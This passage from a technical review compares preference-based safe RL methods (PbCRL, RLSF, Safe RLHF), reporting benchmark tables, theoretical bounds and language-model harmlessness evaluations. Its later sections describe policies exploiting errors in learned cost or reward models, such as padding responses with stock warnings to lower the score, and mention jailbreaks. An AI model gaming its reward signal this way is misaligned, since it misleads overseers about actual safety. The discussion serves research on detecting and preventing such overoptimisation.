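Li and colleagues tested this directly in Safety Gymnasium, a public collection of simulated robot tasks. In three of the tasks (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid), a robot runs forward and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. In the other three, a robot must reach a target (Goal), push a box to a target (Push) or press the right button (Button), and it incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. A run lasts 1,000 steps.

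The preference-based methods never saw these costs. A script that knew them answered up to 20,000 queries per method, so the answers contained no human error. Li and colleagues compared four methods, each with five random seeds:

- PPO-Lag learns from the true cost, using a standard training algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier.
- PPO-BT uses the cost model from Safe RLHF, a plain Bradley–Terry model with safe-or-unsafe labels.
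- PbCRL, or Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning, is their own modification of that model.
- RLSF, or Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback, classifies each step as safe or unsafe. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) introduced it in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*.

The table gives the average true cost of a run after training.

| Task | Budget | PPO-Lag | PPO-BT | PbCRL | RLSF |
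|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 3.26 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 3.66 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 4.05 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 8.20 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 20.05 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 4.26 |

PPO-BT exceeded the budget in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah and Humanoid the excess was smaller than the spread between runs, so the evidence comes mainly from the navigation tasks. When Li and colleagues set the budget to 20 in every task, PPO-BT exceeded it in all six.

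The results for PPO-Lag help to separate errors caused by imperfect optimisation from errors caused by the learned cost model. On Goal, PPO-Lag exceeded the budget by 0.70 collisions per run even though it used the true cost, so that much can come from imperfect optimisation. PPO-BT exceeded the budget by 6.97, and most of the remaining 6.3 are probably due to the cost model. On Button, PPO-Lag finished 1.75 under budget and PPO-BT finished 10.78 over.

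An engineer who saw only the learned cost would have missed most of this. PPO-BT's limit on learned cost is 0, and its policies ended at 0.12 on Goal and −0.51 on Button. On Push the learned cost stayed at 1.62, so the engineer would have seen that training hadn't quite met the limit. That 1.62 isn't directly comparable to the true overshoot of 6.85, because the learned cost is in log-odds and the true cost is in collisions.

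The cost models' accuracy didn't predict which policies would be safer either. On Button, PPO-BT's model was 82 per cent accurate and PbCRL's was 80 per cent, yet the PPO-BT policies had 13 more collisions per run. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) raises the same doubt about reward models. Engineers commonly measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of preferences, but whether that accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy remains an open question.

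### Why the learned cost was too low

Li and colleagues blame the shape of the cost distribution. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others, so a few runs have very high costs. A Bradley–Terry model tends to learn a symmetric distribution, which misses this upper tail. In a sample of 5,000 runs on Goal, the plain model's mean cost was under the limit even though the true mean was over it.

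To test this explanation, they measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions, which reflects how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In each navigation task, the method with the smaller distance ended closer to the budget. On Goal, the distances were 16.8 for PbCRL, 42.7 for PPO-BT and 68.1 for RLSF.

Part of this correlation is built in, because the distance cannot be smaller than the difference between the two means. The explanation also fits less well in a driving simulator. On a task with a blocked road, the distances for PbCRL and PPO-BT were almost the same, at 5.9 and 6.0, but only PbCRL met the budget of 0.1, with a cost of 0.07.

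PbCRL's remedy is a "dead zone" in the loss for the safe-or-unsafe labels. For an unsafe run with learned cost Ĉ, the usual loss is −log σ(Ĉ), which becomes small once Ĉ is well above 0. PbCRL replaces it with

−log σ(Ĉ − δ),

so Ĉ has to be well above δ instead. If Ĉ = 1, for example, setting δ = 1 raises the upward push on Ĉ in training from 0.27 to 0.5. The size of δ matters a great deal, as these results for true cost and return (total reward) show.

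| δ | Goal: true cost (budget 20) | Goal: return | Push: true cost (budget 35) | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 42.50 | 4.15 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 40.26 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 34.86 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 30.91 | 2.96 |

Engineers can tell that 1 is a good choice here only because the simulator reports the true cost. PbCRL also adjusts δ while the policy trains, until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share labelled unsafe. This calibrates only how often runs are unsafe. If both shares are 30 per cent, δ stays the same even when the worst runs cost ten times what the model predicts.

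PbCRL also introduces a loss term that encourages the learned costs to vary. Removing it on Goal left the final true cost almost unchanged at 18.4 but cut the return from 23.4 to 20.7. The dead zone therefore seems to account for the improvement in safety.

Li and colleagues prove that, at every step of training, the dead zone gives each unsafe run a higher learned cost than the usual loss would. The learned cost distribution therefore has a heavier upper tail, meaning that costs above any positive level become more likely. But the proof treats each run separately, without the comparisons between runs. In that simplified setting, with small training steps, the extra cost approaches δ for every unsafe run, so the learned costs of mild and severe runs rise by about the same amount. The theorem does not guarantee that this increase equals the cost that was missing.

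They also prove that the whole algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, under standard assumptions about step sizes and stability. The theorem uses the learned constraint, so it doesn't bound the true cost either.

A simpler remedy is to train the plain model against a stricter budget. Li and colleagues tried budgets of 18, 15 and 10 on Goal instead of 20. This lowered the true cost, but with a worse trade-off between reward and safety than PbCRL achieved. They also object that a designer who has only preference data can't lower the budget, because it is only implicit in the labels. This objection seems too strong, since the designer could ask annotators to apply a stricter standard or set the learned limit below 0. But it would be hard to know how much stricter to be without seeing the true cost.

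### Labels from the policy in training

PbCRL makes 18,000 of its 20,000 queries before policy training and the other 2,000 during training, on runs of the policy. Without the later queries, the true cost was 22.70 instead of 18.50 on Goal and 37.48 instead of 34.86 on Push. Both of the higher costs are over the budget.

The coverage argument predicts this, because labels on old runs give little information about mistakes that only the new policy makes. The test doesn't isolate this effect, though, since the later stage also adjusts δ. The early data were also unusually good because they came from a PPO-Lag agent that had learned from the true cost. An engineer who needs a cost model wouldn't have such an agent.

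Recording the true costs in a fixed dataset helps a policy trained on it stay within the cost limits, but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method met the limits on every task evaluated in a benchmark with such data. Ko and colleagues found that other methods often exceed the limits even when the true costs are recorded.

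Real labels would also contain mistakes. When Li and colleagues corrupted 10 per cent of the preference labels on Goal, the distance between PbCRL's learned cost distribution and the true one rose from 16.8 to 36.8. With 30 per cent corrupted, it reached 82.8, slightly worse than the plain model's 79.6. The test measured only the cost distributions, so it doesn't show how far noisy labels would push a policy's true cost over budget.

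### A cost model that errs on the side of caution

RLSF makes the opposite error. Chirra and colleagues divide each run into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Each step gets its segment's label, and a classifier learns to predict these labels. A perfectly fitted classifier marks a step unsafe when that kind of step occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

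An unsafe step can only ever appear in unsafe segments, so the learned cost is never below the true cost. This gives

J_c(π) ≤ J_ĉ(π)

for every policy, with no margin needed. The result assumes that the labels are free of mistakes and cover every state-action pair, and that the classifier fits perfectly. Chirra and colleagues prove that the gap equals the discounted time the policy spends on safe steps that the model marks unsafe.

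That gap can be very large when segments are long. Suppose 60 per cent of runs include a collision, and the robot crosses a harmless patch of floor equally often in every run. If each segment is a whole run, the patch appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, so RLSF treats it as unsafe. This can't happen when each segment is a single step.

Li and colleagues tested RLSF and attribute its caution to labels on long segments. On Goal, its policies had a learned cost of 89.5 per run, far over the learned limit, and a true cost of 8.2, far under the true limit. Their return was only 5.8, compared with 23.5 for PPO-Lag. On Button, their return was negative.

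Chirra and colleagues got much better results on Goal and Push in their own experiments, where they labelled every step individually because the robot touches the small obstacles only briefly. The table shows their averages over six seeds.

| Task and robot | Budget | True cost with RLSF | True cost with PPO-Lag (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, point robot | 40 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
| Goal, car | 40 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
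| Push, point robot | 35 | 30.5 | 26.1 |
| Push, car | 35 | 27.7 | 20.5 |

On Goal with the point robot, the return was 24.7, close to the 26.2 of the best PPO-Lag run. RLSF exceeded only one budget, which PPO-Lag also failed to meet with the true cost. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that these labels take a lot of effort to collect. A script supplied them here, but a person would have to judge each step separately.

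The budget was zero in several tasks where whole runs served as segments. In six of these tasks, RLSF's policies violated the constraint on between 0.01 and 1.9 per cent of steps. Even the best PPO-Lag runs, which used the true cost, violated it on between 0.16 and 3.9 per cent.

A learned cost can also work for a very different policy. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with the point robot on the Goal task, froze it and used it to train a different robot, Doggo. Doggo's true cost averaged 37.3 against a budget of 40, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the true cost, though its return was somewhat lower. The transfer worked because the cost function used only inputs about the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, and ignored the robot's own motion, so the two robots could produce similar inputs even though they moved differently.

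RLSF selects runs for labelling when they contain states unlike any the evaluator has already seen. In a comparison with three seeds, about 1,950 queries chosen this way worked better than 2,000 chosen at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. This addresses the coverage problem directly, because a policy that reaches unfamiliar states triggers new labels. It wouldn't correct a mistake in a region the evaluator has already labelled.

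### Bounds beside measured gaps

We can roughly compare RLSF's theoretical bound with measured costs. In tests by Li and colleagues, the learned cost was 11 times the true cost on Goal, 4 times on Push and 18 times on Button, so the inequality held in all three tasks but was far from tight. This wasn't a formal test of the theorem, because a neural network trained on a limited number of labels doesn't meet its assumptions exactly.

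The uniform bound would be much looser for PPO-BT. On Goal, its policies exceeded the true budget by 6.97 collisions in 1,000 steps, or about 0.007 per step. The uniform bound could guarantee a gap that small only if the model's error, converted into collisions, were at most 0.007 on every state-action pair. A model that misses one kind of collision has an error of 1 on those state-action pairs, which raises the bound to 1,000, over 140 times the observed excess.

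Neither Li and colleagues nor Chirra and colleagues compare the measured gap with a bound that accounts for coverage. Timor and colleagues did compare their bound with actual gaps, but for numerical rewards and simulated dynamics, so their result doesn't show how loose the bounds are for costs learned from preferences.

### Language models under other judges

The best-known early results come from Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, which trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with fresh prompts and labels each time. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's.

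In direct comparisons by human evaluators, the final model's harmlessness rating rose by 238 Elo points. With a lead of that size, people would prefer its response about 80 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, the rating rose by 268 points. Helpfulness also improved.

Human labels measure harm much more directly than a cost model does, so these improvements show that training against a learned cost can greatly reduce actual harm on such prompts. They don't show whether the policy met a true budget, because the training constraint limited an average score and not the share of harmful responses. The project's crowdworkers also supplied the training labels, so both sets of labels could miss a kind of harm that the workers tended to overlook.

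Dai and colleagues also evaluated the models with a new cost model, trained on data from all three rounds. Because of this overlap in data, the new cost model may share many errors with the ones used in training, which makes it a weak check. It also misclassified about 14 per cent of a balanced test set, nearly six times the rate of harmful responses that human evaluators reported for the final model.

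More recent studies use judges that had no part in training. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the Safe RLHF data and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the results with the starting model.

| Training method | Average learned cost | Share of harmlessness comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | −0.57 | 60.7% |
| RLSF | 1.10 | 54.2% |
| Safe RLHF | −2.97 | 76.5% |
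| PbCRL | −3.03 | 82.1% |

The judge and the cost model rank the four methods in the same order, which is some evidence that the learned cost tracks actual harm. But the win rates of Safe RLHF and PbCRL differ by 5.6 points even though their learned costs are nearly the same. Either the judge detected harm that the cost model missed, or the difference is noise. Li and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary.

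Pandit and colleagues used human evaluators, who favoured their method even on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming keywords. For example, when a writer asked how a character could pick a lock, the cost model scored the response as unsafe, although it said to call a locksmith or wait. Such mistakes make a policy less helpful, and the cost model can also miss harmful responses that lack the keywords.

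A win rate can't establish that a policy meets a cost budget, because it only compares the policy with the starting model. If every response is slightly less harmful than the starting model's, the policy wins every comparison, even if every response is over budget. An outside judge is still useful for detecting exploitation, because the policy wasn't optimised against it. A policy that only exploits errors in its cost model should improve on the learned cost but not in the judge's ratings. This works only if the judge doesn't make the same errors as the cost model.

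To check that a policy meets an absolute cost budget, people have to label the policy's own responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high reward-model score is not enough, and recommends fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* questions whether the ratings labellers give in a controlled setting match what users want later.

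### Stopping where the score stops being useful

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that overoptimisation begins once the policy leaves the range where the learned reward is reliable. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) proposed a constrained version of PPO to keep the policy inside that range. It prevents the policy from pushing any reward model's score past the point where a higher score stops being useful.

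The same idea for costs would be a floor on the learned cost. Suppose the learned cost tracks human judgements of harm down to −3, and the policy scores lower than that only by adding stock warnings. A constraint that keeps the average learned cost at −3 or higher removes the incentive to add them.

Finding the floor requires some measurement of true harm. A floor that works for one policy may fail for another that reaches the same average score with different responses. A policy that stays in the rare region, where the model predicts a cost of 0, remains well above a floor of −3.

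Dai and colleagues (2025) restrict a policy to tokens supported by the reward model's training data. They compared this method with baselines that included constrained PPO, using a larger "gold" model in place of human judgement, and report that their method was better at preventing overoptimisation. They argue that constrained PPO keeps the policy unnecessarily close to the initial model because it ignores where the reward model has data.

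Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on. Training therefore moved the policy towards the region where its reward model was least reliable. However, the gold model is also learned, so these results would not include any harm it missed.
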